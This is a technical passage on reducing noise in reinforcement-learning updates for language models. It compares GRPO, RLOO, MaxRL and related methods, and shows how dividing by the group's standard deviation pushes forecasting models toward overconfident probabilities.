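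Mesnard and colleagues tested this on a task in which the agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and should choose the same number. The reward includes random noise, and the agent also receives feedback that mixes the noise with the action. As the noise grew, ordinary policy gradient became much worse, while the new method was largely unaffected. But the new method did worse with very little noise than with more. Its summary of the feedback still contained traces of the action, so it attributed part of the reward to chance when the agent had earned all of it. Weakening the penalty on those traces made this much worse. In the extreme case, the baseline equals the reward and every advantage is zero, which the paper compares to learned helplessness.

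### The same luck, a different choice

The most informative baseline would include how this particular buyer would have responded to each offer. Suppose everyone who would accept the unsound offer would also accept the sound one. Then 50% of buyers would accept either offer, 10% would accept only the sound one, and 40% would accept neither. If the baseline is the average of a buyer's two responses, the 90% who would respond the same way to both offers produce no update. Each of the other 10% produces an estimate of +0.25, whichever offer they received, because they would accept the sound offer and reject the unsound one.

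No update now points the wrong way, and the variance falls from 0.0613 to 0.0056. It takes 29 episodes, down from 265, to have a 95% chance that at least one has moved the weight toward the sound offer. If the worse offer sold 58% of the time, it would take 149 episodes, down from about 6,600. The number needed now grows with one over the gap between the offers' sale rates, rather than one over its square.

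But a buyer's answer to one offer may reveal nothing about their answer to the other. In that case, 30% would accept both, 30% only the sound offer, 20% only the unsound offer, and 20% neither. The same baseline then only halves the ordinary variance, to 0.0306, and one in five updates points the wrong way. We can't tell from sales records which case is true, because each buyer responds to only one offer.

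In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) study this idea with a model that uses what happened to predict what would have happened if the action had been different but the chance events had been the same. They prove that any account of the chance events gives an unbiased gradient if it matches the environment's probabilities and the model's predictions are exact. The choice among such accounts affects only the variance. The method always reduces variance when luck that affects all actions alike sufficiently outweighs luck that helps some actions and hurts others. With an imperfect model, the bias is at most proportional to the error in its predicted returns.

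Such a model can be easier to learn than one that predicts the future from scratch, because it only has to predict what the action changes. In a video game where a dinosaur must avoid random obstacles, Kim and colleagues' policies hit 3.8% of them, compared with 7.9% for policies trained with an ordinary predictive model. Their results also varied much less between runs.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. To sample a token, the software adds a random number to the model's score for each candidate and picks the highest total. The trainer can therefore replace one search query and reuse the same random numbers for the rest of the episode. This reduced the share of decisions that received credit with the wrong sign to 6.9%, from 21.7% when fresh random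 numbers were used after the change. A three-billion-parameter model averaged 42.7% accuracy, compared with 40.3% for a similar method that used fresh random numbers and generated as much text. However, the search tool and the grader in these tests were deterministic, so all the luck came from the model's own later choices. Reusing the model's random numbers would not remove the luck in a buyer's decision.

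*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) tests the effect of sharing luck that comes from outside the model. A two-billion-parameter language model handled customer requests in a simulated office where tools sometimes failed at random. In one version of the training, eight attempts at the same request faced the same schedule of failures, and in the other, each attempt had its own. Sharing the schedule reduced gradient variance by 40 to 63% at the checkpoints Sakib measured. Final success under tool failures was 66.8% with shared schedules and 61.8% without. But the method did not pass the preregistered main test, which required faster learning in all three pairs of runs, because one pair showed no gain. In a second experiment, where the grader sometimes marked correct work as wrong, sharing the errors reduced variance by 21 to 30% but made almost no difference to learning.

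Sharing luck can even increase the variance. Sakib gives an example much like the seller's, with one weight and a policy that chooses each of two actions half the time. One action always succeeds and the other always fails, but the grader marks 10% of successes as failures. When eight attempts share the grader's error, one group in ten gets eight zeros and produces no update, while the other groups produce full-sized updates. When the errors are separate, most groups lose at most one success. Sharing the error therefore makes the gradient's variance 2.2 times as large, even though it makes the difference in reward between any two attempts less noisy.

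Once the outcome is known, other methods use a language model to judge how much each step contributed. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) revises the estimated value of each step using a *hindsight ratio*. In the seller's case, the sound offer accounts for 54.5% of sales but only 50% of offers, a ratio of 1.09. Multiplying the average success rate of 55% by this ratio gives 60%. The seller must observe many sales to find the ratio. A language model can guess it after a single sale, but may simply credit whatever came before the success. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from an action's real contribution. It recommends checking such estimates by returning to the decision and trying the alternative.

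Forecasting meets the independence condition unusually well because a forecast normally has no effect on the event, so the baseline can depend on whether the event happened. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between forecasts of 0.70 and 0.95 for events with a 70% chance. Subtracting from each score the average of the two possible scores for the same outcome reduces the variance to about an eighth of what an ordinary baseline leaves. The average update correctly favors 0.70, but the update favors 0.95 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Subtracting the same number from both scores can't remove this luck because it affects the two forecasts differently.

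## Comparing a handful of attempts at the same task

Training a value model alongside a large language model takes a lot of compute, and the value model's errors add noise. A popular alternative is to sample several attempts at the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. This works well when the model can try a task repeatedly. But if every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Some versions of the method also give a rare success several times the usual weight, even if it was a lucky guess.

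### Two averages

Suppose the policy makes $G$ independent attempts at one prompt and earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares each reward with the average of the whole group:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Standard GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) doesn't, and it averages only the other attempts:

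$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

The RLOO baseline adds no bias, because the other attempts don't depend on what attempt $i$ did. The GRPO baseline contains the attempt's own reward, which Williams ruled out, but the damage is slight. Separating $r_i$ from the sum gives

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}.$$

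Before the division by the standard deviation, each GRPO advantage is therefore $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage. With eight attempts, the expected gradient points in the right direction but is 7/8 as long as it should be, so a slightly larger step size compensates.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the RLOO estimate is also an average over all pairs of attempts. Writing $s_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $i$, each pair contributes

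$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j).$$

A pair of attempts with the same reward contributes nothing to the model's update. With pass/fail rewards, each pair of one success and one failure makes the success more likely and the failure less likely.

An average of a few attempts is noisy. For the seller at even odds, the variance per attempt is 0.061 with the exact expected return as the baseline and 0.137 with no baseline. Comparing buyers in groups of two gives 0.124, hardly better than no baseline, but groups of eight give 0.070. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small language model and 500 arithmetic questions. With eight attempts per question, the gradient error was already close to that of an exact baseline, and with 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable.

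### A prompt the model solves one time in ten

If the model has a 10% chance of solving a prompt and makes eight attempts, all eight fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. Every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update. A prompt that the model has a 90% chance of solving also produces no update 43% of the time, because all eight attempts succeed.

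*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) argues against giving every prompt the same number of attempts. A moderately difficult prompt may need only two to four attempts to produce both right and wrong answers, while a hard one may need ten before the first success.

In the other 57% of groups, at least one attempt succeeds, so the group average is at least 1/8, which is higher than the true success rate of 0.1. These groups contain 1.4 successes on average ($0.8/0.57$), so their average baseline is about 0.176.

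Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. For pass/fail rewards with success rate $p$, the average error in the GRPO advantage (before any division by the standard deviation) across mixed groups is negative when $p$ is below one half, zero at one half, and positive above it. They conclude that GRPO gives too little credit for correct answers to hard prompts and too small a penalty for wrong answers to easy ones.

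The theorem is correct, but it leaves out the groups in which every attempt got the same reward. Including them changes the picture for the 10% prompt:

| Attempt | Exact advantage | GRPO, mixed groups only | GRPO, all groups | RLOO, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.900 | +0.788 | +0.788 | +0.900 |
| Failure | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.088 | −0.100 |

Successes get 7/8 of the exact credit on every prompt, hard or easy. Leaving out the all-failure groups doesn't change this, because those groups contain no successes. Failures get too large a penalty in mixed groups and none in all-failure groups, which also averages to 7/8 of the exact value over all groups. RLOO has neither error. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the group average is unbiased over all groups.

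How the trainer handles groups that produce no update can still matter. Replacing them with groups from new prompts, drawn in the same way, increases the size of the expected gradient without changing its direction. Retrying the same prompt until a mixed group appears does change the direction, because the prompt with a 10% success rate then counts 1.76 times as much as before, while one with a 50% success rate counts only about 1% more.

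The remedy in the paper, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting, keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. When a group's success rate is below this estimate, the method gives the group's successes more weight and its failures less, and it does the opposite when the group's rate is above the estimate. The adjustment grows exponentially with the difference between the two rates. If the running estimate is 50% and a group has one success in eight attempts, the method multiplies the weight of the success by $e^{0.375}$, about 1.45, and that of each failure by about 0.69, before applying a constant scaling factor.

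Adding this to GRPO raised a four-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%. Across three models and three training algorithms, the mathematics average rose every time, by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

These gains could come from the extra weight the method gives hard prompts, so they don't show that it corrects a bias. With pass/fail rewards, any weights that depend only on the group's rewards leave each prompt's expected update parallel to the gradient of its success rate, so they can only change how much each prompt counts. On one benchmark, the four-billion-parameter model improved by 3.4 points on the hard problems and hardly at all on the others. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed 40%, 50% or 60% also preserved more than half of the gain.

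### A lone success among sixteen

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights much more. If $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the normalized advantages are

$$\hat A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat A^{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

With 16 attempts, a lone success gets a weight of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group gets a weight of 1. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the weights would be 0.94 and 0.5, so the division roughly doubles the weight of a lone success relative to a success in an evenly split group.

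Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, note that the formula gives a lone success this weight whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed. If the model has probability $p_r$ of reasoning its way to the answer, and probability $p_g$ of guessing correctly when it doesn't, its success rate is $p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$. On a question with four options, a model that reasons correctly 10% of the time and otherwise guesses will be right 32.5% of the time, and more than two-thirds of its correct answers will be guesses. Even a question without listed options may have few plausible answers. In a training set of about 7,400 mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues classed 56% as having answers from a limited range, though on nearly all of these a random guess would be right less than 5% of the time.

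SignBalance, an alternative to GRPO, gives every success the same weight and scales the failures so that the group's weights add up to zero. A half-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 43.1% on four benchmarks with a limited set of possible answers, compared with 38.5% under GRPO. On four benchmarks with open-ended answers, the averages were almost equal. This fits the guessing explanation, but a variant called Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the standard deviation, scored no better overall than GRPO in the same test. SignBalance stops a rare guess from getting extra weight, but it can't distinguish a guess from a reasoned answer.

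### How much each prompt counts

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares these methods by the weight $w(p)$ they give to a prompt with success rate $p$, where the expected gradient is the average of $w(p)\,\nabla p$ over prompts. Ordinary policy gradient has $w = 1$. In large groups, normalized GRPO has $w = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts.

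The paper's own method, MaxRL, divides $r_i - \bar r$ by $\bar r$ instead of the standard deviation. Apart from the baseline, it averages the gradient over the successes only, much like imitating the winners separately for each prompt. With $G$ attempts, the weight is

$$w(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p},$$

which approaches $1/p$ as the group grows. The method then maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate, so raising one prompt from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising another from 40% to 80%. Extra attempts usually make the estimate of a fixed objective less noisy, but in MaxRL they also change the objective.

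| Success rate | RLOO | Normalized GRPO, large groups | MaxRL, 8 attempts | MaxRL, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 6.8 | 47 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with four attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128. In training two language models on mathematics with 16 attempts per problem, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. The paper also found that the noise in MaxRL's updates, relative to the learning signal, fell with more attempts, despite the large weights on hard prompts.

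All these tests used a checker that reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of the answers to a prompt that the model can't solve, every recorded success is an error, and MaxRL with 64 attempts gives the prompt 47 times its ordinary weight. RLOO's equal weighting is safer when results depend on luck.

### When a failure beats the average

When scores can take more than two values, a failed attempt can get a positive advantage if the group's average score is lower. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two solutions was correct, with rewards of 1 and 0.5 for right judgments and −1 and −2 for wrong ones. One group averaged −1.125, so a wrong judgment that scored −1 had an advantage of +0.125. In a typical batch from early in training, 18% of attempts were failures with positive advantages.

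CoRPO prevents this by never letting the baseline fall below a threshold for correctness, here zero:

$$b = \max(0, \bar r).$$

The wrong judgment then has an advantage of −1. After training on programming problems, the CoRPO model averaged 65.5% on programming, compared with 67.1% for GRPO, and 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 60.2%. After training on mathematics, it scored 1.5 points lower than GRPO on mathematics and 0.2 points higher on programming. The benefit is therefore small and limited to problems unlike those in the training set.

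If the scores measure what the trainer wants, a less serious failure can correctly receive a positive advantage, because the policy gradient is supposed to prefer −1 to −2. The threshold helps when the differences between failing scores mean little, as may happen when another language model assigns the scores. It also keeps the baseline high while most attempts are failing, and Chung and colleagues found that a high baseline makes a policy less likely to commit early. Applying the threshold to the average score of the other attempts would keep the gradient unbiased.

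### More attempts or more prompts

With a fixed budget, a larger group means fewer prompts in each update. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, build on the analysis by Zhou and colleagues to find the best compromise for RLOO. With $B$ prompts and $G$ attempts at each, the expected squared error of the gradient is

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

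The first term comes from differences between prompts, the second is the noise that would remain with an exact baseline, and the third is the cost of estimating the baseline from a small group. If the total number of attempts $N = BG$ is fixed, these terms become $c_1G/N$, $c_2/N$ and $c_3/(N(G-1))$. The first grows with group size and the last shrinks, so the best size is

$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

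Gong and colleagues estimated these constants partway through training on five tasks, and their figures imply best sizes from about 4 to 24. For three of the tasks, the table uses the same figures to show how much squared error other sizes add over the best size at equal budget.

| Task | Best size | 2 attempts | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting numbers between bases | 4 | +19% | 0% | +19% | +73% | +418% |
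| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18 | +73% | +19% | +4% | 0% | +10% |
| Harder mathematics (DAPO-Math-17k) | 24 | +78% | +21% | +6% | +1% | +4% |

For the two mathematics sets, any group size from 8 to 64 is within about 10% of the best. Differences this small are hard to detect in the trained models. Zhou and colleagues did five runs at each size on GSM8K and usually got the highest accuracy with 32 attempts, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Gong and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the harder set and tested it on ten benchmarks. It averaged 40.8% with groups of 4, 43.7% with 8, 44.2% with 16, 41.4% with 32 and 44.5% with 64. The dip at 32 suggests chance differences between runs matter about as much as group size. Re-estimating the best size during training gave 45.1% and added 7 to 10% to training time.

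Very small groups can also work. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a paper called "It Takes Two" found that GRPO with two attempts per prompt matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. A group of eight attempts at the 10% prompt produces no update 43% of the time. Eight attempts split into pairs across four equally hard prompts produce no update only slightly more often, 45% of the time.

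The best number of attempts per prompt also depends on whether computation or prompts are scarce. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 attempts per prompt with 64 and found that both reached similar peaks, but 5 needed less computation and 64 needed fewer prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound that favors more prompts over more attempts per prompt if every attempt takes the same amount of computation. But the model has to process each prompt only once, so extra attempts become more worthwhile when prompts are long, as they are when a forecaster reads many news articles.

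*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied larger budgets, using about 120,000 hours of processor time on three models. With the number of problems per update fixed, the best group size rose with total computation and then leveled off. In one comparison, groups of up to 2,048 did no better than groups of 512. Larger groups made the model more consistent on easy problems and helped it find rare solutions to hard ones. These results don't contradict the formula above, which is about the error of a single update, whereas Cheng and colleagues were choosing between larger groups and more updates.

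For tasks with a reliable checker, 8 or 16 attempts per prompt is a reasonable starting point. More attempts make sense when prompts are scarce or success is rare, provided the trainer has enough compute.

### What larger groups cannot fix

If the model almost never succeeds, even a large group of attempts is usually uninformative. At a success rate of one in a thousand, all the attempts in a group of 64 fail 94% of the time.

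Larger groups only bring the baseline closer to the expected return, so they don't remove the luck in each attempt's own result. If each buyer hears only one offer, the seller can't form a true group and has to compare results across buyers.

Forecasting has the opposite problem, because the model can make many forecasts of one event but they all share a single result. The update for the earlier policy, which chooses forecasts of 0.70 and 0.95 equally often, favors 0.95 whenever the event happens, no matter how large the group is. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can make the update favor 0.95 even when averaged over both possible results.

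The luck of the event is now in the first term of the error formula, $c_1/B$, which only more questions can reduce. With a fixed number of questions, raising the forecasts per question from 8 to 64 lowers the squared error by only about 4%. If the total number of forecasts is fixed instead, the best group size is three, and groups of 64 have about 16 times as much error as groups of three.

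## Training forecasters on events that happen once

A forecaster may correctly give an event a 60% chance, but the trainer can only score that forecast against whether the event happened. Training can still work because a good scoring rule gives honest probabilities the highest average reward. Standard GRPO undoes this by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which pushes a model toward forecasts of 0% and 100%. Even without that division, a trainer needs many events to average out the luck, so some researchers replace the outcome with a market price or an average over similar events.

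### What a scoring rule pays for

Let $q$ be the true chance of an event and $p$ the forecast. The squared error is $(1-p)^2$ with probability $q$ and $p^2$ otherwise. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for forecasting agents, uses a short calculation to show that the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is luck, which no forecast can reduce. For the forecasts of 0.70 and 0.95 in the first section, luck accounts for 0.21 of the average penalty, and the overconfident forecast adds 0.0625. Because the luck term depends on the questions, Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. (Brier scores below are squared errors, so lower is better.)

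Some scoring rules that look sensible do not reward honest forecasts. If the penalty is the distance $|p-y|$, its average is $q + p(1-2q)$. When $q$ is above one half, this average keeps falling as $p$ rises to 1, so the forecast with the lowest average penalty for a 70% event is 100%.

The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets about four times the penalty of a forecast of 50% under the Brier score, and almost seven times under the log score. The log penalty has no upper limit, so trainers usually keep forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1.

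### Many forecasts, one result

Take any two forecasts of the same event from a GRPO group, $p_i$ and $p_j$. Under the Brier reward, the difference between their rewards is

$$\begin{cases}(p_i-p_j)(2-p_i-p_j) & \text{if the event happens},\\ -(p_i-p_j)(p_i+p_j) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The second factor is never negative, so in any pair of forecasts, as with 0.70 and 0.95, the higher one scores better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. A single outcome therefore determines the ranking of the whole group.

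Averaged over both outcomes, the difference in reward is $(p_i-p_j)(2q-p_i-p_j)$, so the higher forecast gets more reward on average only if the midpoint of the two is below $q$. The model can learn about $q$ from the size of the updates, but not from their direction. Suppose the model forecasts about 70% for an event with a 70% chance of happening. Raising the forecast slightly gains 0.6 per unit of increase when the event happens and loses 1.4 when it doesn't. The event happens seven times for every three times it doesn't, and 7 × 0.6 equals 3 × 1.4, so on average the forecast stays where it is.

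The same reasoning shows how many events the model needs. If its forecasts cluster around $m$, the average push is $2(q-m)$, and luck gives each push a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. For the average update to point the right way 95% of the time, the number of similar events must be about

$$n = 2.706\,\frac{q(1-q)}{(q-m)^2}.$$

When the true chance of each event is 60%, it takes about 65 events to detect the error in a model that says 70%, 260 if it says 65%, and about 1,600 if it says 62%. Multiple forecasts of the same event count only once.

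In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues write that comparing forecasts within a group reduces the variance from outcome noise. Like any baseline, the comparison reduces only the variance from luck that affects all the scores equally.

Repeating a forecast can add little information, as a test by the forecasting company FutureSearch shows. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, an agent based on the language model Opus 4.6 made eight independent attempts at each of 200 difficult questions. On 45% of the questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%, and on 18%, all eight were on the right side. Forecasts for the same question had a standard deviation of only about eight percentage points. FutureSearch could not tell which unanimous misses were poor forecasts and which were good forecasts followed by unlikely outcomes, since an event with a 20% chance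 should happen one time in five.

### Why dividing by the spread rewards overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out what dividing by the standard deviation does when the result is uncertain. Let $r(p,y)$ be the reward for a forecast $p$ when the result is $y$. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the average and typical spread of the group's rewards if the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the same quantities if it doesn't. In a large group, the average advantage of a forecast $p$ is then approximately

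$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A] \approx \frac{q\,\big(r(p,1)-\mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-q)\,\big(r(p,0)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0}.$$

Without the two divisors, this is the true advantage. With them, the result that produces the larger spread counts for less.

To see the effect, suppose the forecasts cluster around $m$ with a small standard deviation $s$. Under the Brier reward, $\sigma_1$ is about $2(1-m)s$ and $\sigma_0$ is about $2ms$. For a cluster at 70%, these are $0.6s$ and $1.4s$, the same 0.6 and 1.4 that kept the honest forecast in place. Division cancels them. A forecast that is $d$ above the cluster now has an average advantage of

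$$q\,\frac{d}{s} - (1-q)\,\frac{d}{s} = (2q-1)\,\frac{d}{s}.$$

The formula no longer depends on the model's current forecast $m$. If $q$ is above one half, training always rewards a higher forecast, even if the current one is already 98%. Scoring by the plain distance $|p-y|$ creates the same incentive. For a 70% event, this incentive leads to a forecast near 100%, which has an average Brier score of about 0.3, worse than always forecasting 50%.

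The log score doesn't help, because division cancels its slopes too. Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias in simulated advantages with a Brier reward, and they expect it for strictly proper rules in general but don't prove it formally. The bias can be invisible at first, because when forecasts are distributed evenly between 0 and 1, the two spreads are equal and division does no harm. As the forecasts concentrate on one side of 50%, the spreads diverge and the push toward the extreme grows stronger.

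Bereket and Leskovec tested this on 10,000 synthetic yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a yes. Their miniature model chose one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%, for each category. After training with standard GRPO, it forecast 1% for every category with a chance below one half and 99% for every category above it. They measured *expected calibration error*, which sorts forecasts into ten bins and averages the gap between the forecasts in each bin and how often the events happened. The error was 0.24 with standard GRPO and at most 0.005 with PPO, RLOO or GRPO without the division. An error of 0.24 makes sense because chances spread evenly above one half average about 75%, which is 24 points below the forecast of 99%.

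They then trained a four-billion-parameter language model on results from an experiment that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes. The model predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. On genes it had not seen in training, its calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other three methods.

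All four methods had nearly the same accuracy, which is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%. It was 75% on the synthetic questions and 67 to 68% on the genes, so a trainer who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem.

The 0.29 is probably higher than a careful trainer would get. Bereket and Leskovec tested the GRPO model as late in training as the others, even though its reward on validation questions had begun to fall much earlier. Both experiments gave the models plenty of evidence, with about 500 questions per category in one and 16 passes through the data in the other. They therefore isolate the bias but don't show how well a model learns when few events resemble each other.

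### Training on real questions

In a 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues ran into the same problem on Polymarket. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with four algorithms: standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, ReMax (which subtracts a learned baseline and also doesn't divide), and Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models on 1,265 questions whose forecast dates all fell after the last training question had settled.

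With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be appropriate because some events are nearly certain, but a forecast of exactly 0 rules the event out. On the question of whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the GRPO model's reasoning described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero", but its final forecast was 0.000.

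Some answers from the model trained without the division switched between English and Chinese or contained gibberish. Turtel and colleagues then penalized such output and added 100,000 automatically generated questions. These changes made both problems less common, and 13.1% of the resulting forecasts were in the extreme ranges.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
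| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models in the table used the larger set of questions. The ReMax model closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. Trained on only the first 10,000 questions and without combining forecasts, ReMax scored 0.199, so the first 10,000 outcomes produced most of the improvement.

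Later experiments left out the division from the start. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions, sampling four forecasts per question and rewarding each by its log score. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model seven times as large, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. But the smaller model was easy to improve, because before training it was hardly better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25.

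A stronger starting model gained less. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model under five strictly proper scoring rules, using 7,076 questions about news events. On 965 new questions, the original model scored 0.186 and the five trained versions scored between 0.165 and 0.173, where lower is better. Always predicting 27%, the share of training events that happened, would have scored 0.204.

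Much of this improvement was in calibration. Training with the Brier score cut the calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057, and training with the log score cut it to 0.043. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the chance that the model gave the first a higher forecast rose only from 72% to 75% in the Brier version, the best of the five on this measure. The trained models also gave low probabilities more often. A model can learn from thousands of unrelated events that most things people ask about don't happen by the deadline.

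The differences between the scoring rules are less certain, because the main comparison used one run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier versions with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance depended on the seed.

*We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that noisy outcomes do not in principle prevent a model from learning to forecast. During pretraining, a language model is sometimes penalized for an excellent prediction because the next word was a typo, but such errors average out over many updates. The comparison is fair if the updates are unbiased, though pretraining can average over trillions of words and these experiments had only thousands of events. More events would not remove the bias caused by dividing by the spread.

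### Coin flips in place of answers

In real forecasting, nobody knows the true probability, so it is hard to measure how much luck slows learning. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them in three ways. In the first, the model's reward depended on how close it came to the correct answer. In the second, Levy replaced each answer with a random label of either 100 or 0, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100, so a problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of the label 100. In the third, the model got a reward only for using the right format.

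Levy then checked the models against the original answers. Accuracy was 0.75 when training used the correct answers and about 0.675 when it used only the format reward. Training on random results gave an average accuracy of 0.65 after 512 problems, with a standard deviation of 0.025 between runs. In one of two early runs, training on random results worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers, and in the other it worked little better than the format reward.

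Levy concluded that the random results usually did harm. The evidence for this is weak, because 0.65 is only one standard deviation below 0.675. The advantage of the correct answers is clearer, at four standard deviations.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that the experiments had used standard GRPO, including the division, and that this weakened the outcome-based results. The derivation above suggests the effect could be large. If the correct answer is 60, the divided update favors answers closer to 100, so a model that answers correctly learns to raise its answer. The results therefore combine the harm from luck with the harm from the division, and only repeating the experiment without the division could separate them.

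Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real questions, giving them a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia articles. These models ended up forecasting 50% for every question. Levy attributed this to outcomes being too noisy for training at this scale. Normalization alone would not explain the result, since it tends to push forecasts away from 50%. *Future-as-Label* shows that a few thousand outcomes can be enough for a larger model that gets relevant news in its prompt.

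### Averages over similar events

One solution is to average out luck before training. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) tried this in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, where a model had to estimate an American football team's chance of winning from a given point in the game. Scoring each forecast against the actual winner failed. A single result is a noisy label, and every play in a game shares that result, so a hundred plays don't provide a hundred independent labels.

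Singh and colleagues replaced the actual result in the reward with the share of past teams that had won from a similar situation. If 400 past games match the situation and the true chance is 60%, this share has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 49 for a single result. With this reward, a seven-billion-parameter model that gave its forecast without written reasoning was as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a much stronger model with no training for the task.

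When ordinary training rewarded only the final probability, the model's reasoning became incoherent. Singh and colleagues prevented this by either leaving out the reasoning or applying the training update only to the forecast. The original failure shows that a good forecast may follow from bad reasoning, but not that actual results are useless as labels, because noisy labels and corrupted reasoning both contributed to it. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, likewise warn that a coherent explanation may not support the model's conclusion, a problem that is especially hard to detect before the result is known.

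Averages also leave out any feature that isn't used to define a "similar situation". For example, if only the score and the time remaining define it, the average ignores a quarterback's injury mentioned in the prompt, so the model gets no reward for taking the injury into account. In the football study, a simple table of past results had the same Brier score as the trained model. Singh and colleagues attribute the betting market's small remaining advantage to live information that neither the table nor the model had.

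An election or a merger may have too few closely similar cases to average, and broadening the definition of similarity mixes in events with different probabilities.

### Market prices as targets

A prediction market gives a probability for a single event, even when there are no similar events. On Polymarket, a share that costs 60 cents and pays \$1 if the event happens implies a probability of about 60%. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that market prices are better training labels than outcomes when the training data contain few similar events, and that outcomes are better when there are many.

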